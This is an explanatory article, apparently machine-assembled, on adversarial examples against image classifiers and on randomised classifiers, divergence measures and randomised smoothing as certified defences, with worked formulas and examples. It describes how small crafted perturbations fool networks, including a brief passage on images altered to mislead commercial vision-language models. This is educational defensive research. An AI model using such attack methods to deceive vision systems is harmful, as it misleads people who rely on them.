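# Randomised classifiers, KL divergence and randomised smoothing as defences against adversarial examples

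## What are adversarial examples and randomised classifiers?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. Most of the research uses photographs, and the alteration is usually too small for a person to notice. For example, a classifier can label a picture a gibbon when it still plainly shows a panda. One family of defences adds randomness to the classifier, which then either uses a single random draw to choose the label or takes a vote over many draws. The theory of both methods depends on limiting how much the label probabilities can change when the input changes slightly. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average log-ratio between two probability distributions, is one measure of that change.

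NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces adversarial examples against simple spam filters back to 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a neural network classified correctly, picked a wrong label for each, and ran an optimisation routine to look for the smallest change that would produce that label. Finding the true minimum is hard, so they approximated it. For every network and every image they tried, they found a nearly identical image that the network misclassified. A fair share of these images also misled other networks, including some trained on different data.

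They also compared random noise with adversarial changes, and the result is important for any defence that uses noise. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to 0%.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple explanation. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. An attacker raises each pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers each pixel with a negative weight by ε. This changes the sum by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. They argued that neural networks are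 close enough to linear for the same attack to work, with the gradient (the direction in which the network's error rises fastest) in place of the weights. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) illustrates the method with their picture of a panda, which a network classified as a gibbon after the attack. The change to each pixel was about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store.

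Larger models are still vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used techniques around a decade old to alter images so that commercial vision-language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, confidently described something other than what a person would see.

### Norms, budgets and the attacker

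Write x for the original image, as a list of d numbers, and δ for the attacker's change, so that the classifier receives x + δ. What counts as a small change? The natural answer is one that a person cannot see, but Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, point out that this is very hard to formalise. Researchers therefore put a cap on the size of δ, in one of two norms as a rule:

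$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\dots+\delta_d^2}\qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

The ℓ2 norm of δ is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change δ makes to any single number in the input. The attacker may use any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ α, where α is the attacker's budget.

An ℓ2 budget allows a large change in one place or small changes in many. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 length of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 (the whole range from black to white), 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every value at once, provided that none moves far. A common limit is 0.031, or 8 steps out of 256. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures with 3,072 numbers each, changing every number by 0.031 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.7. Saying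 that a classifier withstands changes "up to 0.5" is therefore nearly meaningless unless the norm is stated.

The set-up also specifies what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model. Few real attackers know this much, but NIST says that studying such attacks tests a system against the worst case. If the defence is randomised, "everything" might include the random numbers themselves. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the usual convention, in which the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, the defence, and the distribution of the noise, but not which noise will come up next.

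### Three things that (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) can mean

Suppose a system with three labels (cat, dog and fox) assigns the numbers (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to a photograph of a cat. Three easily confused kinds of classifier could produce these numbers.

An ordinary neural network ends in a softmax step, which turns its raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one. The network then returns the label with the largest number. This involves no randomness, although people often call the numbers probabilities. If the network gives "cat" 0.7 for a photograph, it returns "cat" every time it is run on that photograph. The 0.7 is a score, and it need not match the frequency of anything. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a simple softmax classifier on MNIST, it was wrong on 99.9% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%.

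A randomised classifier chooses its answer at random, with probabilities that depend on the input. Over a thousand runs on the same photograph, it might return "cat" about 700 times, "dog" about 200 times and "fox" about 100 times. The usual way to build one is to add fresh noise on every run to the input or an inner layer of an ordinary network, called the base classifier.

A smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often under noise. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each coordinate, Cohen and colleagues define it as

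$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

where f is the base classifier and c runs over the labels. Here 0.7 is the share of noisy copies of the photograph that f labels "cat". The answer is "cat" every time, because 0.7 is the largest share. (These shares have no fixed relation to softmax scores. A network that scores "cat" at 0.7 on the clean photograph might label 95% of the noisy copies "cat", or 30%.)

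By this definition the smoothed classifier is deterministic. But nobody can compute the shares exactly when f is a neural network, so in practice a program makes a number of noisy copies of the input, counts the votes, and abstains if the vote is too close. This sampling reintroduces some randomness. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes how to remove it by drawing the noise once and taking the majority answer over those same draws for every later input.

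*Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) gives a definition that covers all of these objects. A probabilistic mapping is a function m that sends each input x to a probability distribution m(x) over the possible outputs. When the outputs are labels, m is a randomised classifier, and its answer is a label ŷ drawn from m(x). A deterministic classifier is the special case in which m(x) is a point mass, meaning that one label has probability 1. The ordinary network above and the smoothed classifier both have m(x) = (1, 0, 0), whatever the network's softmax scores are. Only the classifier that draws its answer has m(x) = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

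### Risk when the answer is a draw

For a deterministic classifier the loss on one image is 0 if the label is right and 1 if it is wrong. When the answer is a draw, Pinot and colleagues replace this in their 2021 paper with the probability of a wrong answer, which is one minus the probability of the true label y. Risk is the average of that loss over the distribution 𝒟 of images and their true labels:

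$$R(m)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\,1-m(x)_y\,\big]$$

Adversarial risk is the same average after the attacker has made the worst change that the budget allows to each image:

$$R^{\mathrm{adv}}(m;\alpha)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\alpha}\big(1-m(x+\delta)_y\big)\Big]$$

In the cat example, the output distribution at the original photograph is P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Suppose the worst change within the budget moves it to Q = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The loss is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 before the attack and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 after it. If every image in the data distribution behaved like this one, the risk would be 0.3 and the adversarial risk 0.5, so the attack would add 0.2 to the risk.

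A smoothed classifier with the same shares does better here. "Cat" still leads by 0.5 to 0.4 after the attack, so the loss stays at 0. But if the attacker had reached (0.45, 0.46, 0.09), the smoothed classifier would answer "dog" every time, for a loss of 1, while the classifier that draws its answer would have a loss of 0.55. The loss from drawing rises gradually as the attack lowers the share for "cat", whereas the smoothed classifier's loss stays at 0 until another class overtakes "cat", then jumps to 1.

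When a classifier draws its answer at random, it is also unclear which inputs are adversarial examples. At Q, the classifier is wrong on half of its draws. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) makes this point, so its security definition scores the attacker by how often submitted inputs succeed and does not assume a fixed set of bad inputs.

Randomness adds 0.3 to the loss on a clean photograph that the most common label would get right. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) treats a randomised classifier as a random choice among deterministic ones. On that view, its ordinary risk is the average of their risks, so the best of them does at least as well as the mixture. Any reason to use randomness must therefore come from its effect on adversarial attacks.

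Randomising can reduce adversarial risk because the attacker chooses δ before the classifier is drawn, so a single δ has to work against all the possible draws. Suppose two deterministic classifiers are both right on the clean photograph, and each can be defeated by some change within the budget, but no change defeats both. Each classifier alone has an adversarial loss of 1 on this photograph. If a coin toss picks between them after the attacker has chosen δ, the loss falls to 0.5. This example was chosen for convenience, and whether real networks allow this sort of gain is an empirical question.

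### Failed attacks and proofs

The figure of 0.5 for the cat assumes that no other change within the budget does more damage than the one that led to Q. This is very hard to check for a neural network, because the supremum is taken over a continuous set with thousands of dimensions. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the whole problem of minimising worst-case error as computationally intractable for modern networks. A successful attack gives a lower bound on the adversarial risk, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because a better attack may exist.

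Empirical robustness means that the known attacks have failed. The main way to achieve it is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to cut one network's error on their own attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. But *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) gives the standard objection that such training protects only against the attacks its designers anticipated, so a new kind of attack may still succeed.

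Certified robustness means that a proof covers every change within the budget. For a deterministic classifier, the proof shows that the label at x + δ equals the label at x whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ α. It does not show that the label is correct, since a classifier that labels every picture "cat" also satisfies this condition. For a classifier that draws its answer at random, the proof limits how far the probabilities can move. If it shows that no change within the budget can lower the probability of "cat" by more than 0.2, we know that the loss on the photograph cannot exceed 0.5 without having to find the worst δ.

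Proving things about large networks is difficult. Exact methods determine whether a harmful change to a given input exists, but Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that no one had scaled them past about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes). Conservative methods work on larger networks because they can leave some safe inputs uncertified. Randomised smoothing does not require reasoning about the network's internals, because its theorem needs only the probabilities of the base classifier's answers under noise.

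Proofs of robustness are difficult, but they became attractive because defences without them had a poor record. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. The next year Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, all presented as robust to white-box attack and none with a proof. Seven, some of which used randomness, worked largely by depriving the attacker of useful gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and the other in part. The paper also points out that a defender has to show that no attack can work, while an attacker needs only one that does. A proof can show this for the norm and budget it states, but failed attacks cannot, however many there are. By 2025 NIST listed adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the three classes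 of defence that had held up, and noted that the first two reduce accuracy.

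## Why measure robustness by a divergence between outputs?

A deterministic classifier is robust if an attack does not change its label. This definition has no clear meaning when the label is random. If a classifier answers cat, dog or fox with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), two runs on the same photograph give different labels 46% of the time, even without an attack. An attacker changes the probabilities, so a definition of robustness has to limit how much they can change. That requires a measure of the difference between two distributions, and many exist.

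### (α, ε)-robustness

Pinot and colleagues gave the following definition in 2021. Choose a divergence D, meaning a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are equal. A randomised classifier m is (α, ε)-robust with respect to D if, for every input x and every perturbation δ,

$$\|\delta\|\le\alpha\;\Longrightarrow\;D\big(m(x),\,m(x+\delta)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

Here m(x) is P and m(x + δ) is Q, and ε (a number here, not the noise) limits the difference between them.

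As with proofs for deterministic classifiers, meeting this condition does not make the labels correct. Pinot and colleagues point out that P already reflects accuracy, because if P gives the right label a high probability and Q is close to P, then Q does too. So a developer can measure accuracy on clean images and use ε to bound how much an attack can reduce it.

No deterministic classifier that uses more than one label can satisfy the definition for every input, unless ε is large enough to permit a complete change of answer. If we turn a photograph that the classifier labels "cat" into one that it labels "dog", in steps no longer than α, the label has to change at one of the steps, and there the output distribution jumps from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0). Smoothed classifiers are also deterministic, so their certificates apply to one image at a time. A classifier that draws its answer at random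 can satisfy the definition, because its probabilities can change gradually from one photograph to the other.

The 2019 version of the definition is more lenient, because it exempts a share γ of the inputs:

$$\Pr_{x}\Big[\exists\,\delta,\ \|\delta\|\le\alpha:\ D\big(m(x+\delta),\,m(x)\big)>\varepsilon\Big]\le\gamma$$

With γ = 0.05, the distribution may move by more than ε for up to one image in twenty. Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019) show in *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples* that this condition includes the ordinary idea of robustness as a special case. They let D be the "trivial distance", which is 0 if two distributions are equal and 1 if they differ at all. For a deterministic classifier, the condition then requires that the label never change for at least a fraction 1 − γ of the inputs.

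The same note connects robustness to differential privacy, a standard for publishing results computed from a database. Differential privacy requires the distribution of the published result to stay almost the same when one row of the database changes. If we replace "databases that differ in one row" with "images that differ by at most α", and use the Rényi divergence defined below for D, we get the robustness condition with γ = 0. Noise-adding methods developed for privacy can therefore also protect classifiers.

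### Four ways to measure the difference

Write p_c and q_c for the probabilities that P and Q give to label c. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event A, where an event is a set of labels. It equals half the sum of the differences for the individual labels:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A\,\lvert P(A)-Q(A)\rvert=\tfrac12\sum_c\lvert p_c-q_c\rvert$$

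KL divergence is the average of the log-ratio ln(p_c/q_c) when the label comes from P:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_c p_c\ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

A label with p_c = 0 contributes nothing, and a label with q_c = 0 but p_c > 0 makes the whole sum infinite. Rényi divergence has an adjustable order β, which can be any positive number other than 1:

$$D_\beta(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\beta-1}\ln\sum_c p_c^{\,\beta}\,q_c^{\,1-\beta}$$

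Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities:

$$H(P,Q)=\Big[\sum_c\big(\sqrt{p_c}-\sqrt{q_c}\big)^2\Big]^{1/2}$$

Suppose that there are two labels and an attack moves the output from P = (0.9, 0.1) to Q = (0.8, 0.2). Total variation is half of 0.1 + 0.1, which is 0.1. For KL divergence the order of the distributions matters:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.8}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.2}\approx 0.1060-0.0693=0.0367$$

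$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=0.8\ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.9}+0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.1}\approx-0.0942+0.1386=0.0444$$

The table gives all the values for this pair. Different rows use different scales, so a KL divergence of 0.037 is not a smaller change than a total variation of 0.1.

| Measure | P first | Q first | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 to 1 |
| Hellinger | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0 to √2 |
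| KL | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0 to ∞ |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.061 | 0.105 | 0 to ∞ |
| Rényi, order ∞ | 0.118 | 0.693 | 0 to ∞ |

The asymmetry of KL divergence can be extreme. If P = (0.999, 0.001) and Q = (1, 0), then KL(P‖Q) is infinite, while KL(Q‖P) is about 0.001. The 2021 definition avoids the problem because it covers every input: the attacked image also counts as a starting point, with the original image within reach, so the limit ε applies in both directions. But a bound for one particular image, or for most images, has to state which distribution comes first. (The 2019 definition puts the attacked one first, and the 2021 definition puts it second.)

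van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, collect the properties of the Rényi family. As β approaches 1, the Rényi divergence approaches KL divergence. At order ∞ it is the logarithm of the largest ratio p_c/q_c. It never decreases as the order rises. For the pair above it is 0.020 at order ½, 0.037 at order 1, 0.061 at order 2 and 0.118 at order ∞. A bound at order 2 is therefore also a bound on KL divergence.

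### Which measure fits classification?

In 2019 Pinot and colleagues proposed three criteria for choosing D: it should suit the task, a bound on it should imply bounds on many other measures, and it should be easy to compute. They judged total variation the best on the first criterion and Rényi divergence the strongest on the second, and noted that Rényi divergence also has good computational properties.

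Total variation suits classification because a wrong answer is an event. If no event can change in probability by more than ε, then neither can the event "the answer is wrong". Averaging this over all images gives a theorem from the 2021 paper: if m is (α, ε)-robust with respect to total variation, then

$$R^{\mathrm{adv}}(m;\alpha)\le R(m)+\varepsilon$$

So a classifier with a 15% error rate on clean images and ε = 0.1 has an error rate of at most 25% under attack.

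Total variation also comes close to the original idea that the label must not change. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, define it equivalently as the smallest probability that a label drawn from P differs from one drawn from Q, over all ways of coordinating the two draws. In the cat example, where the attack moves (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the total variation is 0.2, so we can coordinate the draws to give the same label 80% of the time. When both answers are deterministic, total variation and KL divergence are both 0 if the answers agree. If they differ, total variation is 1 and KL divergence is infinite, so any finite limit on KL divergence rules out a change of label.

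Unlike KL divergence, total variation satisfies the triangle inequality, so limits add up along a chain of images. If changing the input by α moves the output by at most ε = 0.1, changing it by 3α moves the output by at most 0.3. An image always classified as "cat" must then be more than 9α away from any image always classified as "dog". When α is large compared with the real distance between classes, the classifier must be less certain about some images.

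Total variation can still overstate the damage. Gibbs and Su compare two distributions over ten outcomes with the uniform distribution. One gives 0.6 to a single outcome and 0.1 to each of four others, and the other gives 0.2 to each of five outcomes. Both have a total variation of 0.5 from uniform. Suppose these are label distributions and an attack makes each of them uniform. In the first case, a true label that had probability 0.6 falls by 0.5, but in the second no label falls by more than 0.1. Total variation is the same for both because it measures the largest change in probability over all sets of labels, whereas an image has only one true label. The KL divergences differ, at 1.075 and 0.693, but neither equals the rise in error.

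### Which bounds imply which?

The second test rests on a simple rule. If D is never larger than some increasing function f of another measure D′, then a classifier that is (α, ε)-robust for D′ is (α, f(ε))-robust for D. The most useful case is Pinsker's inequality:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

Pinsker's inequality turns a bound on KL divergence into a bound on the extra errors an attack can cause. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) dates the first version to Pinsker in 1964, with further versions by Csiszár and Kullback in 1967. Published formulas can differ by a factor of two because some authors, including van Erven and Harremoës, define total variation without the ½.

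The bound on total variation that we get from KL divergence can be larger than the true value. For P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.8, 0.2), the total variation is 0.1, but KL(P‖Q) = 0.0367 gives a bound of 0.135, and KL(Q‖P) gives 0.149. Total variation is symmetric, so both bounds are valid and we can use the smaller. The bound is almost exact for a small change when the two classes have nearly equal probabilities, such as from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51).

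Pinsker's inequality becomes useless for large divergences. At a KL divergence of 2 it only shows that total variation is at most 1, which is always true. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality there:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}}$$

This bound gives 0.93 at a KL divergence of 2 and stays below 1 for any finite divergence. Pinot and colleagues use a different pair of inequalities and get 0.91 at the same point. These improvements matter little for a defence, because a guarantee that the error rate rises by at most 91 percentage points has no practical use.

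A bound on total variation does not imply a bound on KL divergence. The change from (0.999, 0.001) to (1, 0) has a total variation of 0.001 and an infinite KL divergence. For Hellinger distance H, Gibbs and Su give the inequalities H²/2 ≤ TV ≤ H, so a bound on either H or total variation implies a bound on the other. They also give H² ≤ KL. A bound on KL divergence therefore implies bounds on both distances, and a bound on a Rényi divergence of order above 1 implies a bound on KL divergence.

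Divergences of high order also limit the ratio between probabilities, which total variation does not. At order ∞, if D(Q‖P) ≤ ε, then Q(A) ≤ e^ε P(A) for every event A. If the classifier is wrong 1% of the time on an image and ε = 0.1, its error rate after the attack is at most about 1.1%, whereas a total variation of 0.1 would allow 11%. For finite orders, Pinot and colleagues use a weaker form of this bound, which becomes trivial as the order falls to 1. KL divergence, the order-1 case, therefore does not guarantee that an attack increases the probability of a rare error by only a limited factor.

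A stronger measure is harder to satisfy. Changing the output from P = (0.999, 0.001) to Q = (1, 0) would hardly matter to anyone using the classifier, but it makes KL(P‖Q) infinite, which violates any finite limit.

### Which measures are easy to work with?

With ten labels and known probabilities, all four measures take a few lines of arithmetic. But in practice we can't compute the exact P and Q for a neural network under noise, so the theory uses the divergence between the noisy versions of the two images, before the network processes them.

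The data processing inequality makes this possible. If X and X′ are random variables and ψ is any function, then

$$D\big(\psi(X),\psi(X')\big)\le D(X,X')$$

where D compares the distributions of the two variables. It holds for total variation, KL divergence and Rényi divergence. For total variation the reason is easy to see. The event "the network answers cat" is the same as the event "the noisy image falls in the region that the network labels cat". Every event about labels is thus also an event about noisy images, so the largest difference over labels cannot exceed the largest difference over images.

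Merging two labels can reduce the KL divergence between two output distributions. In the cat example, the divergence from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) is 0.097. If we merge dog and fox into "not cat", the distributions become (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5), and the divergence falls to 0.082. Merging discards information about how the two distributions differ, and no later step can restore it.

To apply this to a defence, let X and X′ be the original and attacked images with noise added, and let ψ be the network. Any bound on the divergence between the noisy images then also holds for the divergence between their label distributions, however large or complicated the network is. If the developer adds the noise at an inner layer instead, the inequality covers only the layers after it, and the developer must also bound how much the earlier layers can magnify the attacker's change. The method's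 weakness is that it gives the same bound for every network, so two noisy images that are easy to tell apart get a large bound even if a particular network gives them almost identical label distributions.

The divergence between noisy images involves thousands of dimensions, and here additivity helps. If two distributions each consist of independent parts, the KL divergence between them is the sum of the divergences between the parts:

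$$\mathrm{KL}(P_1\times P_2\,\|\,Q_1\times Q_2)=\mathrm{KL}(P_1\,\|\,Q_1)+\mathrm{KL}(P_2\,\|\,Q_2)$$

When the noise on each number in a CIFAR-10 picture is independent, the KL divergence between two noisy pictures is the sum of 3,072 one-dimensional divergences, one for each number. Rényi divergence adds up in the same way. For Hellinger distance H, the value of 1 − H²/2 for the whole picture is the product of its values for the individual numbers.

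Total variation does not break up in this way, because the total variation for each draw does not determine the total variation for several draws together. For P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.8, 0.2), it is 0.1 for one draw and 0.17 for two independent draws. For (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), it is also 0.1 for one draw, but it is still 0.1 for two. *Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2024) proves that computing total variation exactly is #P-complete for two distributions that are each made of n independent yes-or-no variables. This means the problem is at least as hard as every counting problem in the class #P, and no efficient algorithm for it is known.

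This supports the 2019 paper's claim that total variation is hard to compute, but only for exact answers and general distributions. *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2022) shows how to approximate it efficiently for distributions with independent parts. Pinot and colleagues give a short exact formula for two Gaussian distributions with the same spread, the most common case in this field. A defender who adds Gaussian noise therefore has no computational reason to use KL divergence and Pinsker's inequality instead. KL and Rényi divergence have a greater advantage for other kinds of noise, where total variation may have no known formula.

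Rényi divergences, which include KL divergence as the case of order 1, come up often because additivity and the data processing inequality almost determine the choice of divergence. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019) proved in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* that, under a mild condition about finite values, any divergence with both properties is a weighted combination of Rényi divergences of different orders. We need additivity to add up the noise over pixels and the data processing inequality to carry the result through a network, so we end up with a divergence of this kind.

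### What KL divergence leaves out

KL divergence measures how much the whole distribution changes, which doesn't by itself determine whether the most likely label changes. Moving from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) changes the most likely label, with a KL divergence of about 0.0008. The label stays the same when moving from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.60, 0.40), even though the KL divergence is about 0.46, nearly 600 times as large.

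Whether this is a defect depends on how the classifier chooses its label. If it samples the label from its output distribution and the first label is correct, the small change raises the error rate by 0.02 and the large one by 0.39, so KL divergence ranks them correctly. A smoothed classifier returns the most probable label, so only the small change harms it. Switching to total variation does not help, because the change of 0.02 reverses the top label and the change of 0.39 does not.

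Whether a bound on either measure protects the top label depends on the margin between p₁ and p₂. Pinot and colleagues prove that the top label is safe if p₁ ≥ p₂ + 2ε, where ε is the limit on total variation. For (0.99, 0.01) the margin is 0.98, so the top label is safe even with a limit of 0.39. For (0.51, 0.49) the margin is only 0.02, so a limit of 0.02 is too large to guarantee this. Certified radii come from conditions of this kind.

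KL divergence also doesn't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones. If the first label is correct, moving from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1) improves the classifier, but the KL divergence is still 0.31. It doesn't depend on which labels the classifier confuses, either. Suppose a car's classifier gives an image of a stop sign the probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for "stop", "give way" and "speed limit 100". One attack moves 0.1 from "stop" to "give way", and another moves it to "speed limit 100". Both produce a KL divergence of about 0.038 and a total variation of 0.1, although the second is far more dangerous.

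Wasserstein distance can distinguish the two attacks. It requires a table of distances between labels, which someone has to choose by judging how bad each mistake is. To turn P into Q, we move probability from one label to another, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total of the probability moved times the distance it moves. If "stop" and "give way" are 1 apart and both are 10 from "speed limit 100", the first attack has a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 and the second a distance of 1. If all labels are 1 apart, Wasserstein distance is the same as total variation. Otherwise, multiplying a bound on total variation by the largest distance in the table gives a bound on Wasserstein distance, but this treats every mistake as if it were the worst one.

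In 2021 Pinot and colleagues justified using total variation and Rényi divergence on the grounds that a bound on one or the other implies a bound on each of the other measures they considered, including Hellinger and Wasserstein distance. They left open whether these two are better choices than the alternatives.

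## How does added noise limit the damage to a sampled answer?

A developer can make any classifier (α, ε)-robust by adding Gaussian noise to the image before it enters the network. If the noise is large compared with an attacker's change δ, noisy copies of x + δ are hard to tell from noisy copies of the original image x, so the network has to label them in similar proportions. When ε is measured in total variation, its guaranteed value depends only on the ratio of the attacker's budget α to the noise level σ.

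### Two overlapping clouds

Suppose we add an independent Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ to each of the d numbers in the image. The noisy copies of the original form a cloud centred on x, and those of the attacked image form a cloud of the same shape centred on x + δ. Consider a single number in the image, and let x and δ stand for its value and its change. The log-ratio of the two densities g and g′ at a point z is

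$$\ln\frac{g(z)}{g'(z)}=\frac{(z-x-\delta)^2-(z-x)^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{\delta^2-2\delta(z-x)}{2\sigma^2}$$

KL divergence is the average of this log-ratio when z comes from the original cloud. There z − x averages zero, which leaves δ²/(2σ²). The noise on each number is independent, so we add up the divergences for the whole image:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The formula is the same in both directions, so it does not matter which cloud comes first.

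For the Rényi divergence of order β we need the integral of g^β g′^(1−β). Completing the square in the exponent turns this product into another Gaussian density multiplied by exp(β(β − 1)δ²/(2σ²)). The density integrates to 1. Taking the logarithm of the remaining factor, dividing by β − 1 and adding over the image gives

$$D_\beta=\frac{\beta\,\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Total variation requires the event whose probability differs most between the clouds. That event is the set of points where the original cloud is denser, which are the points closer to x than to x + δ. Its boundary lies halfway between the centres, at a distance of ‖δ‖/2 from each. Only the noise along the direction of δ can carry a point across it, and that noise is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ. A noisy copy of the original therefore lands on its own side with probability Φ(‖δ‖/(2σ)), where Φ(t)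 is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw is below t. A noisy copy of the attacked image lands there with probability 1 − Φ(‖δ‖/(2σ)). The difference is

$$\mathrm{TV}=2\Phi\!\Big(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{2\sigma}\Big)-1$$

If ‖δ‖ and σ are both 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.5 and the total variation is 0.383. Pinsker's inequality gives a weaker bound of 0.5. An attack twice as long as σ gives a total variation of 0.683, and one three times as long gives 0.866. To keep total variation below 0.1, σ must be at least about four times the attack's length.

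The number of pixels does not appear in any of these formulas. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 0.5 × √3,072, or about 28, over fifty times the length of the attack in this example. But almost all of that noise is at right angles to δ and does nothing to hide the attack.

The data processing inequality then extends the bounds to the network's output. If m(x) is the distribution of the network's label on x plus noise, m is (α, ε)-robust with ε = 2Φ(α/(2σ)) − 1 for total variation and ε = βα²/(2σ²) for Rényi divergence, whatever the network's weights are. Pinot and colleagues (2021) prove this. Their theorem misprints the denominator of the Rényi bound as 2σ, but the proof gives 2σ². At σ = 0.5 the printed formula gives half the correct bound.

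### From overlap to error rates

For total variation, we already have the bound R^adv ≤ R + ε. With α = σ = 0.5, ε is 0.383, so a classifier that is right 82% of the time on clean images is right at least about 44% of the time under attack (82 − 38.3).

Pinot and colleagues conclude that for such classifiers, minimising the ordinary risk also controls the adversarial risk. They add that robustness and accuracy still conflict. More noise reduces ε but makes the images harder to classify, which raises R.

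Subtracting 38.3 points is slightly too pessimistic. Only one kind of event changes by that much: one with probability 0.31 under the original cloud and 0.69 under the attacked one. Suppose that the network is wrong on a share p of the noisy copies of an image. In the worst case, these copies are the ones that lie furthest in the direction of δ. Moving the cloud by α then raises the share of wrong answers to

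$$\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{\alpha}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem about the best test for telling two distributions apart, no other arrangement of the errors is worse. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* points out that this kind of reasoning applies to the average of any bounded function under the noise, and the error probability is one such average.

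The curve is concave in p, so evaluating it at the overall risk also bounds the average over images. A risk of 0.18 becomes at most 0.534, which raises the guaranteed accuracy from 44% to 47%. Knowing the risk of each image gives a stronger guarantee. Suppose four-fifths of the images have an error probability of 5% and the rest have 70%, which also averages 18%. Under attack these probabilities rise to at most 26% and 94%, so the guaranteed accuracy is about 60%.

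Rényi divergence gives a multiplicative bound, which suits classifiers that rarely make errors. For any event A and any order β above 1,

$$Q(A)\le\big(e^{D_\beta(Q\|P)}\,P(A)\big)^{\frac{\beta-1}{\beta}}$$

Let A be the event that the answer is wrong, and average over the images. The exponent is below 1, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the powers is at most the power of the average. This gives the bound in the 2021 paper:

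$$R^{\mathrm{adv}}(m;\alpha)\le\big(e^{\varepsilon}R(m)\big)^{\frac{\beta-1}{\beta}}$$

A higher order brings the exponent closer to 1, but for Gaussian noise it also increases ε, which equals βα²/(2σ²), so we can choose the order that gives the smallest bound. For a classifier with a 1% error rate and noise twice as large as the budget (σ = 2α), the best order is about 6. The multiplicative bound is then 4.0%, compared with 20.7% from total variation and 3.4% from Neyman–Pearson. For an error rate of 18% and σ = α, the multiplicative bound is 70%, which is worse than the 56% from total variation.

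### The entropy bound

In 2019 Pinot and colleagues had published a different bound, which uses KL divergence and the entropy of the output:

$$R^{\mathrm{adv}}(m;\alpha)-R(m)\le 1-e^{-\varepsilon}\,\mathbb E_x\big[e^{-H(m(x))}\big],\qquad H(P)=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

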